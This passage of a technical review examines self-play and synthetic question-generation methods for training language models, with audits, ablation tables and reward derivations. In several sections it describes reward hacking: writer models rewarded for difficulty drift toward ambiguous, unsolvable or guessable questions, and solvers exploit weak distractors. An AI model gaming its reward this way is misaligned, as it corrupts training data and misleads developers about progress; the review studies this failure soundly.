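Three experts with PhDs audited *CoDiQ* (2026), a system that generates questions of controlled difficulty. They rated 200 questions, some accepted by the pipeline and some rejected, on whether each was clear, complete and logically valid. The experts agreed well (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.76). They judged 18% of the accepted questions faulty and about 10% of the rejected ones sound. These were difficult reasoning questions, so the figures can't stand in for the missing ones on Webscale-RL, but they give reason not to assume that an automatic check leaves few errors.

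### Choosing web pages by topic

Webscale-RL filters documents that others have already collected. In *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model searches the open web for documents instead. The developer supplies a domain, such as mathematics, and the model divides it into narrower topics, for example from calculus to differential equations to the method of undetermined coefficients. A program accepts a new intermediate topic only if its name closely resembles the title of a Wikipedia article. The narrowest topics skip this test, even though they are the ones the program uses as search terms.

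The program then cleans the search results in four steps:

1. It filters web addresses against lists of allowed and blocked sites.
2. It keeps pages whose titles are close in meaning to the topic.
3. It strips out menus, adverts and repeated layout blocks.
4. It normalises the text and removes near-duplicates.

Only the first step could favour reliable pages, and only by the site's reputation. After the cleaning, training proceeds much as in SPICE.

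Li and colleagues compared the full cleaning with a basic version that only extracts the text from the HTML, using scores averaged over eleven benchmarks. This comparison comes closer than any other evidence to measuring the effect of document choice.

| Base model | Basic cleaning | Full cleaning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.0 | 43.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
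| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 24.0 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 30.9 | 32.6 | 1.7 |

All four models improved, so full cleaning probably helps a little. But for the smaller Qwen3 model, two of the eleven benchmarks account for nearly three quarters of the gain. One of the two, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions, so its rise of 5.4 points is about 11 more correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering web addresses, filtering by relevance and removing duplicates all contribute, but they didn't test these steps separately. It is also unclear from the scores whether cleaner pages led to fewer false gold answers or to questions on more useful topics.

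Li and colleagues also compared WIST with their own reimplementation of SPICE, which used a curated collection of mathematical documents. WIST scored higher with the three larger models in the table but lower with the smallest (24.5 against 25.2). They suggest that noise on the open web affects small models more, and that small models divide a domain into topics less reliably. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Full cleaning helped the smallest model least, though one might expect it to help that model most if noise were the main problem.

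For each page, the writer proposes eight pairs, and a rule-based test rejects any that are malformed or that a program couldn't verify. The paper doesn't list the rules, but such a test can detect an empty field, output that doesn't parse or a multiple-choice answer that isn't one of the four letters. It could also search for banned phrases. It can't determine whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues define the test as receiving only the question and the gold answer, so it can't check whether the page supports the answer either. All nine faulty pairs from the astronomy page could pass.

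WIST also skips a page if, for every pair from it, the solver's eight responses are all marked right or all marked wrong. This removes some pages with damaged gold answers that no response could match, but also pages whose questions are sound but too easy or too hard. It doesn't catch false gold answers that the solver sometimes matches.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best where a program can check correctness reliably, and that law and medicine are harder because several answers may be acceptable. With medicine as the domain, though, the larger Qwen3 model in the table still rose from 40.2 to 55.0 on three medical benchmarks, so any errors introduced by the web pages didn't prevent it from improving. SPICE reached 53.1 with a corpus based on PubMed.

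### Multiple choice or short answers

A multiple-choice format prevents most comparison errors. The checker compares two letters, so a solver can't lose its reward by paraphrasing the gold answer or rounding a number differently. But the writer has to make sure the other options are wrong, and a solver may guess the correct option by chance. A short-answer question needs no options, but its gold answer has to be the only acceptable one, in a form the solver is likely to reproduce. SPICE's prompt for choosing a format recommends short answers for documents that allow "a single clear correct answer".

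Liu and colleagues compared question formats by training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on multiple-choice questions only, on short-answer questions only, and on both. The first three columns of scores below are the published averages, and the last is the plain average of the eleven benchmark scores in the paper's appendix.

| Format | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall, as published | Overall, recalculated |
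|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Short answers only | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing multiple-choice and short-answer questions is best overall, which they attribute to multiple-choice questions providing reliable verification and short-answer questions encouraging flexible reasoning. But the published overall averages for the two single formats don't match the benchmark scores behind them. Recalculating the averages puts short answers alone slightly ahead of the mixture, by less than any reasonable margin of error. The ranking also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Seven of the eleven test mathematics, and if mathematics and general reasoning count equally, the mixture is first again, averaging 42.8 against 41.3 and 42.2 for the single formats.

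The results differ more clearly by subject. Training on short answers gave a score 5.6 points higher in mathematics than training on multiple choice, but 3.9 points lower in general reasoning. Marking errors could explain this, since Math-Verify requires an exact match for words and would wrongly reject more short answers on general topics than in mathematics.

Practice with the test format is at least as likely an explanation. The general reasoning benchmarks are largely multiple choice, and so is the original AMC, a school mathematics competition. The model trained on multiple choice did better on AMC than the one trained on short answers (61.0 against 54.5), even though it did much worse on the MATH-500 problems (70.8 against 82.0). Liu and colleagues link the AMC result to the competition's format. An audit of 150 pairs in each format would give better evidence of the error rates than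 any of these scores.

### Hiding part of the source

A more radical way to avoid false gold answers is not to have a model write them. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, turn a piece of the source text into the gold answer:

1. GPT-5 reads a text and selects several consecutive sentences, lines of code or steps of a solution that contain important reasoning.
2. It replaces them with a marker that shows the gap. The removed text is the gold answer.
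3. It writes at least ten alternatives that resemble the removed text in style and length but are meant to be wrong.
4. A program shuffles the gold answer in with some of the alternatives.
5. The solver reads the text with the gap and picks an option, and the checker compares its choice with the stored one.

Suppose the text is the astronomy page and the removed sentence is the one about Voyager 1 flying past Jupiter in 1979. The writer doesn't calculate anything, so it can't produce the false answer of 379 years. It also doesn't write a separate question, which might have a false premise or not match the answer. Unlike in SPICE, the solver is given the rest of the page, so it can identify the club that meets on Thursdays.

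A model still writes the alternatives, and one of them may also be right. If the hidden sentence says that Ganymede is wider than Mercury, the model might offer the alternative "Ganymede, the biggest of them, is narrower than the planet Mars", which is true and fits the gap just as well.

One of the paper's own examples has a similar problem. In a program that stores a grid of five rows with five integers each, the hidden line reserves memory for a row. The gold answer reserves room for five integers, while one alternative reserves room for five memory addresses. On ordinary computers an address takes up at least as much space as an integer, so the alternative wastes some memory but still works. The gold answer is defensible because the solver has to pick the option that "best fills" the gap. But the training program gives the same reward of 0 for this alternative as for a line that would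 crash.

Lu and colleagues found that with only three options, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved most of the mathematics items too easily, often by finding flaws in the alternatives instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, over 70% of the items produced a mixture of right and wrong responses. But adding options also makes it more likely that a second one is right. If each alternative has a 2% chance of also being right, independently of the others, the share of items with a second right option rises from 4% with three options to about 15% with nine. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

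Copying also preserves any mistake in the source. If the hidden sentence is "The Solar System has nine planets, and Jupiter is the largest", one obvious alternative replaces nine with eight. A solver that chooses this alternative loses the reward even though the alternative is true.

Some of the sources in *Golden Goose* are quite likely to contain mistakes. The mathematics comes from a forum where users post solutions that are sometimes incomplete. The programming problems come from a part of an existing dataset in which another model wrote the solutions and there are no tests to check them, so a gold answer can match its source exactly and still be a model's mistake.

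For noisy web pages, the gold answer may not be an exact copy of the source text. GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a passage of about 100 to 600 words, then removes part of it. If it summarises, GPT-5 has written the gold answer itself, and any mistake in the summary becomes part of the item. Lu and colleagues used this version to build 180,000 cybersecurity items from web scrapes, so the method offers the least protection on noisy web text, where it would be most useful.

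They filter only these web items. The model they intend to train attempts each item 16 times, and they remove the item if all 16 attempts are right. This removes gaps that are easy to fill from the surrounding text, but it keeps items that the model always gets wrong and items where its choices are split between two defensible options. They leave the items from textbooks, forums and programming problems unfiltered because they consider them good and difficult enough. They report no human audit of either the web items or the unfiltered ones.

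Lu and colleagues call an item effective if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. For a model that had already trained heavily on an older set of 136,000 items, about 70% of their own 700,000 items in mathematics, programming and science were effective, compared with 25% of the older items. Effectiveness measures difficulty, so an item with two right options can easily qualify.

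Training on the new items improved benchmark scores. For a 4-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled, the score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.7 to 73.8, while more training on the older data alone lowered it to 70.4. The cybersecurity items raised the average on three benchmarks from 74.6 to 79.0, though more than three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark.

### Taking the answer from a knowledge graph

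Copying works when the answer is in one place. For questions that connect several documents, *SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) first converts scientific papers into a knowledge graph, a network of pieces of information (nodes) joined by labelled links (edges) that show how they are related. A node can be a paragraph, figure, table, equation, concept or claim.

The graph is built in three stages. First, rules record the layout of each paper, such as which caption belongs to which figure. Second, a pattern search finds phrases like "As shown in Figure 3" and links the sentence containing the phrase to the figure. Third, a program finds pairs of nodes that are similar in meaning, and a model that handles both text and images labels the relation between them, for example as "supports" or "contradicts". A further step links nodes from different papers as the same concept if their similarity score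 is above 0.85.

To create a question, the program follows one or more edges through the graph. The writer turns this path into a question, and the gold answer comes from the content of the last node. The solver receives neither the graph nor the path. If the graph is correct, the writer has less opportunity to invent an answer, but it can still write a question that doesn't match the path.

The main risk then shifts to building the graph. The layout rules and the pattern search are unlikely to cause many errors, but the later links depend on a similarity score or a model's judgement. Suppose one paper mentions the moons of Jupiter and another says there are four Galilean moons. The two phrases are close in meaning, so the program might link them as the same concept. A path across that link could then produce the question "How many moons does Jupiter have?" with the gold answer 4. That answer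 would be wrong even though both papers are correct, because Jupiter has dozens of other moons.

Park and colleagues include a reward for following valid paths, but it wouldn't detect false edges. It measures the share of steps in the path that correspond to an edge in the graph, and a false edge counts as much as a true one. Since the program finds each path by following edges, the published formula should give nearly every path the highest score.

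Another mechanism might catch the false link. The system lowers its confidence in links that are repeatedly involved in wrong answers and eventually removes them. A solver that knows Jupiter has more than four moons would keep giving an answer that the system marks wrong, and the system would eventually remove the link. But it would also remove a true link if the questions that depend on it were too hard for the solver.

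Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 450 questions from 50 papers. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.3% on questions that require three steps through the graph, and from 54.7% to 61.2% on those that require two. However, another table in the paper gives the two-step score with the full reward as 44.8, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The test questions also came from a graph built by the same pipeline. Experts reviewed them, but if a false answer got past the review, a model that had learned the same mistake would be marked correct.

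Nobody has reported how many edges in these graphs are wrong. An audit would need to sample the edges as well as the finished pairs, because one wrong edge can invalidate every question whose path includes it. The method may also be harder to apply to ordinary web pages, which rarely have the numbered figures and tables that the pattern search relies on.

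## Why rewarding difficulty favours faulty questions

The choice of documents, question formats and answers limits which faults a writer can make. If the writer is also being trained, its reward determines which kinds of question it produces more often. SPICE and R-Zero both reward difficulty, which they measure by how often the solver's responses agree with the gold answer. But solvers disagree with a gold answer either because the question is demanding or because something is wrong with it, and the count of matches does not show which.

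### SPICE's reward for the writer

If a question has pass rate p, the variance of the solver's marks is

Var = p(1 − p)

and Liu and colleagues give the writer

reward = exp(−(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, so the reward is highest when four of the eight responses match.

| Matches out of 8 | Variance | Writer's reward | Total size of the solver's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
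| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 |

From five matches to eight, the values fall in the same way they rose. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of the eight advantages, which is always 16 times the variance. The argument for the reward is that the questions that earn the writer the highest reward also change the solver most.

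The writer's update works like the solver's, except that each group consists of questions from the same document. Suppose a page yields seven sound questions that the solver always answers correctly and one ambiguous question on which its answers split four to four. The average reward is 0.16, so the ambiguous question gets an advantage of +0.84 and each sound question gets −0.12. The update therefore makes the writer more likely to produce questions like the ambiguous one.

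### Which faults earn the most

The following results are derived from the formula, not measured. The derivation assumes that each response has a fixed chance of matching the gold answer and averages the reward over the possible numbers of matches in a group of eight. When that chance is even, the average reward is 0.91 rather than 1, because the eight responses don't always split four to four.

| Fault | Chance of a match | Average reward |
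|---|---|---|
| A damaged or arbitrary gold answer that no response reaches | 0 | 0.04 |
| A question about an unnamed club's meeting day, with the solver guessing | 1/7 | 0.44 |
| Four right answers, each equally likely, with one stored | 1/4 | 0.68 |
| An unanswerable question with four options, with the solver guessing | 1/4 | 0.68 |
| Two equally likely readings, with one stored | 1/2 | 0.91 |
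| A false gold answer that the solver also gives half the time | 1/2 | 0.91 |
| A false gold answer that the solver always gives | 1 | 0.04 |

A sound question that the solver gets right half the time also averages 0.91, so the reward can't distinguish it from a question with either of the two faults that score the same. The reward does discourage the crudest errors, such as the miscalculated 379 years, which would earn the writer almost nothing.

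The false answers that do pay are the ones the solver half believes. Take the outdated page that lists nine planets. If the solver answers nine in four responses and eight in the other four, the writer earns the maximum, while training pushes the solver towards nine. (Whether more training could correct such a belief is a separate question.)

This problem probably gets worse as training continues. A sound question gets easier as the solver improves. When Liu and colleagues froze the writer at step 200 and tested its questions on later solvers, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. For a single question, that rise would cut the reward from 1.00 to about 0.47. An ambiguous question needn't get easier, because even a better solver has no way to determine which reading the stored answer is based on. SPICE may limit this effect because its writer and solver share weights, so the solver may come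 to favour the reading the writer usually uses.

Testing the derivation would require an audit of saved pairs, grouped by number of matches and training step, with annotators who know neither. If the derivation is right, ambiguous and guessable questions should be over-represented among pairs with two to six matches, and more so as training continues. A second run on the same documents, with a question-writing model that is never updated, would show how many of those faults were present from the start.

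### Where the faults lie in practice

The closest equivalent to this test on a fixed set of tasks comes from software. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check the fix in place of a gold answer. They used two language models to look for tests that require something not mentioned in the report. They counted a task as flawed only if its tests, when run, rejected an alternative fix that one of the models judged reasonable.

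A model with 9 billion parameters then attempted each task eight times. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Flaws were therefore most common among tasks with a pass rate of zero, where SPICE's reward is lowest. As expected from the derivation, those tasks hardly affected training. They supplied 0.9% of the groups with any non-zero advantages, whereas the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5%.

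One of these tasks asks for a warning about an outdated kind of input but doesn't give the wording, and the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one training group, all eight responses added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because they phrased it differently. SPICE would have given a writer a reward of 0.82 for this task.

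But people wrote these tasks and tests for their own purposes and were not rewarded for difficulty, so the audit shows where faults lie before a reward has had any effect. It also gives a reason not to read too much into the derivation, since questions in the middle of the range can start out with far fewer faults than those at the bottom.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, examined questions from a writer being trained for difficulty. They ran R-Zero, whose writer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's responses agree on the most common answer. Unlike SPICE, R-Zero also filters questions by difficulty, training the solver only on those where the most common answer accounts for 30% to 80% of the responses.

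In each of five rounds, Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. A valid question had to be self-contained and consistent, and have an answer that could be graded. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the difficulty filter, only 27.64% were valid.

Those last two percentages imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. If both come from the same 200 questions, 34 of the 79 valid questions (43%) and 89 of the 121 invalid ones (74%) passed. That gap is too wide to be sampling error. The gap is the most direct evidence that selecting for middling agreement selects for faults, although a model made the judgements.

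A larger set of questions from the same five rounds, taken after the filter, included 1,317 invalid ones. Of these, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. Most of the rest were poorly formed.

This mixture probably wouldn't carry over to SPICE. In R-Zero the gold answer is the solver's most common answer, so even an impossible question has a gold answer that some responses match. SPICE takes the gold answer from a document, so many impossible questions would get no matches and give the writer a reward of 0.04. Ambiguous and guessable questions would still get high rewards.

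Li and colleagues also tested whether the invalid questions harmed training. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 1,273 questions, which shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original set. In the second set, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, with instructions to keep the topic and change the difficulty as little as possible. The model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired set, so the original questions barely improved it. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from having a much stronger model rewrite 40% of the questions, which could improve them in ways other than validity.

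### Other rewards based on difficulty

Liu and colleagues compared their reward with three others, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The two middle columns below show what the earlier derivation gives for each reward, for a solver guessing among four options and for one with an even chance of matching.

| Writer's reward | Rule | Guess among four | Even chance | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
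| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if all or none match | 0.65 | 0.50 | 40.7 |
| Threshold | 1, but 0 if all or none match | 0.90 | 0.99 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 1 at p = 0.5, falling in a straight line to 0 at either end | 0.48 | 0.73 | 43.6 |
| Variance (SPICE) | The formula above | 0.68 | 0.91 | 44.9 |

Absolute Zero is an earlier self-play method in which a model writes programming tasks and a program runs the code to get the answers. Its rule gives a higher reward to a question the solver can only guess at than to one it gets right half the time. This looks like the worst of the four rules in the ablation, but the evidence is weak because all eleven benchmark scores in the Absolute Zero row match those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero method, which uses no documents. The row may therefore describe a different system rather than SPICE with a different reward.

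That leaves a range of 41.4 to 44.9. The two rewards that peak at one half did better than the threshold, but the difference between them is only 1.3 points. But *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper suggests that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of the system.

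As with the question formats, these scores don't show which reward produces more accurate question-answer pairs. Finding that out would require auditing pairs from each run.

### Adding a quality score: CasePlay

*CasePlay* takes the view that middling difficulty isn't enough and adds a separate reward for quality. Its starting point was the trial of SPICE on medical case reports. That run produced 7,915 questions with a pass rate of one half, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, rated a random 5,000 of them on three scales from 1 to 5:

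- clue integration, or whether the answer depends on several facts from the case;
- reasoning depth, or whether it takes more than one necessary step;
- option quality, or whether the wrong options are plausible and of the same kind as the right one.

The 31.3% that scored 0.6 or less on the 0-to-1 scale had an average of at most 3.4 out of 5 before rescaling.

To test whether the low scores mattered, the researchers built two matched training sets from the questions with a pass rate of one half. One was a random selection, and the other contained only questions that scored above 0.6. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 on seven medical and biology benchmarks before training, 63.5 after training on the random set and 64.3 after training on the filtered set. The filtered set produced three times the gain, but the two trained models' averages differ by only 0.8 points. In the paper's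 main experiments, scores on single benchmarks varied between training runs with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points, so this comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The method makes two changes to the loop, the first of which deals with repetition. Given a whole case report, a writer tends to return to the most prominent facts, usually the diagnosis. Before training starts, the writer extracts up to four non-overlapping "knowledge points" from each report, each backed by explicit evidence. One report describes a woman with eosinophilic gastroenteritis, an inflammation of the gut. Its points include that her symptoms returned when doctors reduced her steroid dose, and that another drug, adalimumab, brought remission. The program then assigns the points in turn, so successive questions from the report cover different facts. Without knowledge points, 64.5% of the questions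 were about diagnosis.

The second change is the rubric reward. The solver answers each question four times without the report, and the share of correct answers sets a difficulty reward with R-Zero's formula. The solver also rates the question on the three scales, this time with the gold answer and the writer's reasoning in view. The program standardises each of the four scores within the group of questions from the same report and combines them:

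writer's advantage = difficulty + 0.2 × (clue integration + reasoning depth + option quality)

Difficulty still has more weight than any other single score. Raising the rubric weight to 0.2 increased the share of questions with mixed results from 27% to 38%. Larger weights lowered accuracy because the questions became complex without suiting the solver's level.

| Version | Average on seven benchmarks |
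|---|---|
| Before self-play | 63.1 |
| Writer never updated | 63.2 |
| SPICE | 63.7 |
| Without the rubric reward | 64.3 |
| Without knowledge points | 64.9 |
| Full method | 66.2 |

Removing either change lowers the score by more than a point. The fixed writer's low score also supports rewarding difficulty in some form, because a writer that never adapted gave the solver almost nothing to learn. DARC, a method that gives the writer explicit difficulty targets, reached 65.0.

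The options scale comes closest of the rubric's three scales to testing whether the gold answer is true, since it mentions fair discrimination of one best answer. But the prompt doesn't include an instruction to solve the question or check the answer against the report. A judge that sees the gold answer and a fluent argument for it is also likely to accept both. The solver's ratings correlated with DeepSeek-V3.2's at 0.705 on average, which shows that the two models rate quality similarly. The options scale also gives its top mark to options that stay attractive until the end, and these are the most likely to include a second right answer.

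Two of the paper's examples show what this leaves open. One question asks for the most likely finding when doctors suspect eosinophilic gastroenteritis. The gold answer is "Dense intramucosal eosinophils", which the name of the disease nearly gives away. Another asks for the most appropriate next therapy for the woman with the steroid problem, and the gold answer is adalimumab. The report establishes that the drug worked for her, but one case can't establish that it is the best choice for patients like her.

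### Rewarding only valid questions

A stricter approach gives no reward for difficulty until a question has passed a validity test. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, with a reward of one minus the solver's accuracy. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this reward as a common choice for questions that some responses solve and others do not. Unless questions that no response solves are excluded, an unsolvable question earns the maximum reward because its accuracy is zero, and Lai and colleagues point out that this makes the reward easy to exploit.

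They tested the idea on indefinite integrals. The writer supplies a function and its integral, and a program checks that differentiating the integral gives the function. If it doesn't, the pair gets no reward, however hard it is. Because invalid pairs went unrewarded, the writer learned to produce valid questions before it learned to produce harder ones. The share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% at the start to 65.2% by step 50, while the valid questions became slightly easier. Difficulty then increased, and by step 200 the solver's pass rate on valid questions had dropped from 42.0% to 17.6%, with 75.5% of the pairs valid.

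Web text offers no check as reliable as differentiation. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues had to use a language model as the judge, and developers working with web text would have to do the same. The reward is then only as reliable as the judge, and the model that writes the questions may learn to produce faults that the judge misses.

Li and colleagues trained the solver to be that judge. Their method, R-Quest, begins with 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, and loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid one. During self-play, each new question then goes through these steps:

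1. The solver responds nine times and may call the question invalid. If more than half of the responses do, the writer receives a negative reward.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is essentially the same exercise, the reward is zero.
3. The solver answers ten more times, and the writer earns most if half of the responses agree.

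The second step is there because R-Zero's question-writing model had become repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample of its filtered questions. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but its clustering split the most common type across 22 clusters, which weakened the penalty.

R-Quest keeps R-Zero's difficulty filter, yet GPT-5.6 Sol rated 94.5% to 97.5% of its unfiltered questions as valid from the fourth round to the tenth, compared with 49.0% for R-Zero in the tenth. On the seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, well below the untrained model, while R-Quest finished at 51.92. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a separate run of R-Zero, which peaked in round four and then lost accuracy through round 15. R-Quest also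 collapsed in the later rounds without its validity test, but declined only mildly without the comparison of exercises.

The test is strict. On 297 held-out questions, the final solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions) was 72.93%. It must therefore have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. A developer with the whole web to draw on could tolerate losing two in five valid questions, provided that the lost questions aren't mainly the hard ones.

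A valid question can still have a false gold answer. R-Quest and R-Zero both take their gold answers from the solver's majority vote. Nearly all of R-Quest's questions were valid, but among the valid ones from round ten for which GPT-5.6 Sol could establish a reference answer, the majority answer was right for 54.69%. For R-Zero, the equivalent figure was 2.06%.

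## Filtering out wrong answers

Even a valid question can have a false gold answer, as in R-Quest, so many developers also filter the answers. Most of these filters have a model answer the question again or rate the stored answer. They differ in what they give the model, which may be the source passage, a larger pool of documents or the gold answer itself, and in how much agreement they require to keep a pair.

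### Round-trip consistency

The idea is older than today's chat models. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, trained three small models on human-labelled questions and ran them in sequence on unlabelled text:

1. An extractor picks a short answer from a passage.
2. A question generator writes a question that the answer should fit.
3. A reader receives the passage and the question, but not the extractor's answer, and picks an answer of its own.
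4. A program keeps the pair if the two answers match.

In their example, the passage says that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. The extractor picks "1903", the generator writes "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the reader also picks "1903", so the pair passes the test. But a bad question can pass too. If a passage contains only one date, a reader that has to pick something will probably choose that date for any question beginning with "when".

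Alberti and colleagues applied two sets of these models to 8 million passages. One set produced 2.4 million pairs that passed the filter, and the other produced 3.2 million. Models pretrained on the filtered pairs did better at reading comprehension than models pretrained on unfiltered ones. Alberti and colleagues also read 46 of the kept pairs and 44 of the discarded ones, and judged 39% of the kept pairs and 16% of the discarded pairs correct.

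A kept pair was therefore more than twice as likely to be correct as a discarded one, but most of the kept pairs were still wrong. If those small samples are typical, the test rejected roughly 67% to 76% of the wrong pairs and 38% to 49% of the correct ones. Current models are far better at writing pairs than these were, and the rates won't carry over to them.

In *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) generated questions from 10 million short Wikipedia passages. They gave their reader only the question, without the source passage, and it had to answer from 50 passages that it retrieved from Wikipedia. They call this global filtering, and they call the older method, which gives the reader the source passage, local filtering. "On which day does the club meet?" would pass the local test, because the reader has the passage about the club, but would probably fail the global one.

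Of 279.2 million distinct questions, 64.9 million (23.2%) passed. Lewis and colleagues report accuracy gains of 9% over local filtering and 14% over no filtering. Some of the rejected pairs were sound, because the global test also rejects a correct pair whenever the retriever misses the right passage or the reader model gets the wrong answer from it. This could happen often on the open web, where an obscure fact may appear on a single page.

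### Answering again from the writer's documents

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, built a similar test into a training loop. One model is both the writer and the solver of the questions, and it can use a search engine in both roles. The writer starts from a gold answer, drawn from 50,000 answers in public question sets, and searches for facts to build a question that leads to it. The writer therefore can't invent a gold answer, but its question may lead to a different answer or to none. The loop needs a filter because the writer's reward is one minus the solver's accuracy, a rule that Lai and colleagues called easy to exploit.

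Each new question goes through these steps:

1. Simple rules reject a question that is empty or very short, that contains the answer, or that the writer produced without searching.
2. The program gathers every document the writer retrieved and mixes in four unrelated ones from other questions.
3. A model answers the question from these documents, without searching.
4. A judge compares that answer with the gold answer, and the program discards the question if they differ.
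5. The solver attempts each surviving question five times, with the search engine but without the writer's documents.

The ablation used a model with 7 billion parameters. The top row below averages the paper's scores for that model before training.

| Version | Three general benchmarks | Four multi-step benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No re-answering test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
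| Test with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Test with one | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Test with four | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Test with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the test, training hardly improved the model. With it, the score on general questions rose by about ten points, which is a large effect for one filter. The multi-step results are much less clear, because they go up and down as the number of unrelated documents changes. With seven unrelated documents, they are worse than in the run without the test. One of the four multi-step benchmarks has only 125 questions, so I wouldn't be surprised if a repeat put the runs in a different order.

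By default, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct re-answered the questions. It is more than four times the size of the model being trained, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model to filter the questions.

A question can pass even if it has other correct answers, because passing shows only that the documents lead to the gold answer. In one case, the question was just "Temptations singer" and the gold answer was Otis Williams. The group has had many singers, but the writer's documents featured Williams, so a model reading them could easily name him. Lu and colleagues add the unrelated documents partly to make it harder for such questions to pass.

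During training, the share of questions that passed the test rose from almost none to about half. The test rejects some valid questions, which the team prefers to letting faulty ones through. The team also tried giving the question-writing model a reward of −0.1 instead of 0 for each rejected question, but the supply of valid questions collapsed. Nearly every question fails early in training, so the penalty discourages whatever the model is doing without steering it towards anything better. Its output became more random, and even more of it failed.

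Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used a similar test to prepare a fixed set of pairs for search agents. A model reads a document together with related ones and writes a hard question, an answer and a chain of reasoning. Another model call checks all three for problems, such as a question that needs only one source, and sends its objections back for revision. A separate call then receives only the question and the documents and derives the answer from scratch. If its answer doesn't roughly match the proposed one, the pipeline discards the pair.

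Agreement is informative because the proposed answer is hidden. A model that sees "379 years" beside a tidy argument may accept it, while a model that has to do the subtraction will get 369. Agreement is also stronger evidence when more answers are possible. One question in *TRACE* has only two possible answers, both airlines, so a model that guesses will agree with the stored answer half the time. Another asks for the name of a boxing venue, "Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall", which a model would not guess by chance. The paper's ablations test its reward method rather than this filter, so they don't show how many wrong answers the separate call catches.

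*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) checks both that the documents contain the evidence and that the solver could find it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a set of documents and writes a question. It then answers the question twice, once from those documents and once from 40 documents returned by a keyword search. The pipeline keeps the question if the two answers share enough words. The solver will later use the same keyword search, limited to five searches of five documents each. It would learn nothing from a question whose evidence the search never returns.

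The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of words in each answer that also appear in the other. Goel and colleagues chose it over an exact match to avoid discarding too many questions. "Edwin Lutyens" and "Sir Edwin Lutyens" refer to the same person and score 0.8. But "12 March 1979" and "13 March 1979" are different dates and still score 0.67, so a low threshold would let some wrong answers through. The prompt also includes an instruction to reply "Answer not found in documents" when the model finds no answer. Two such replies match perfectly, so the program has to remove them separately.

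Adding the verified questions to existing training data raised exact-match scores on all four benchmarks, by 2.8 to 9.7 points. A model trained with unverified questions did worse, although the paper shows this only as a curve. A third model, trained on the verified questions alone, made no progress. Goel and colleagues cite that run as further support for verification, but all of its questions had passed the filter. If anything, the run suggests that passing the filter doesn't make a set of questions sufficient for training.

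### DARC: readers of the document vote on the answer

A re-answering test discards a pair when the new answer disagrees with the stored one. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) instead takes the gold answer from a copy of the solver that can read the document. The model that writes the question is also prompted for an answer, but that answer isn't used.

They train the writer first, on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general web text. For each document the writer gets a target pass rate of 80%, 50% or 20%. A judge checks whether the document supports the question, and an unsupported question earns −1. For the others,

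reward = 1 − |pass rate − target|

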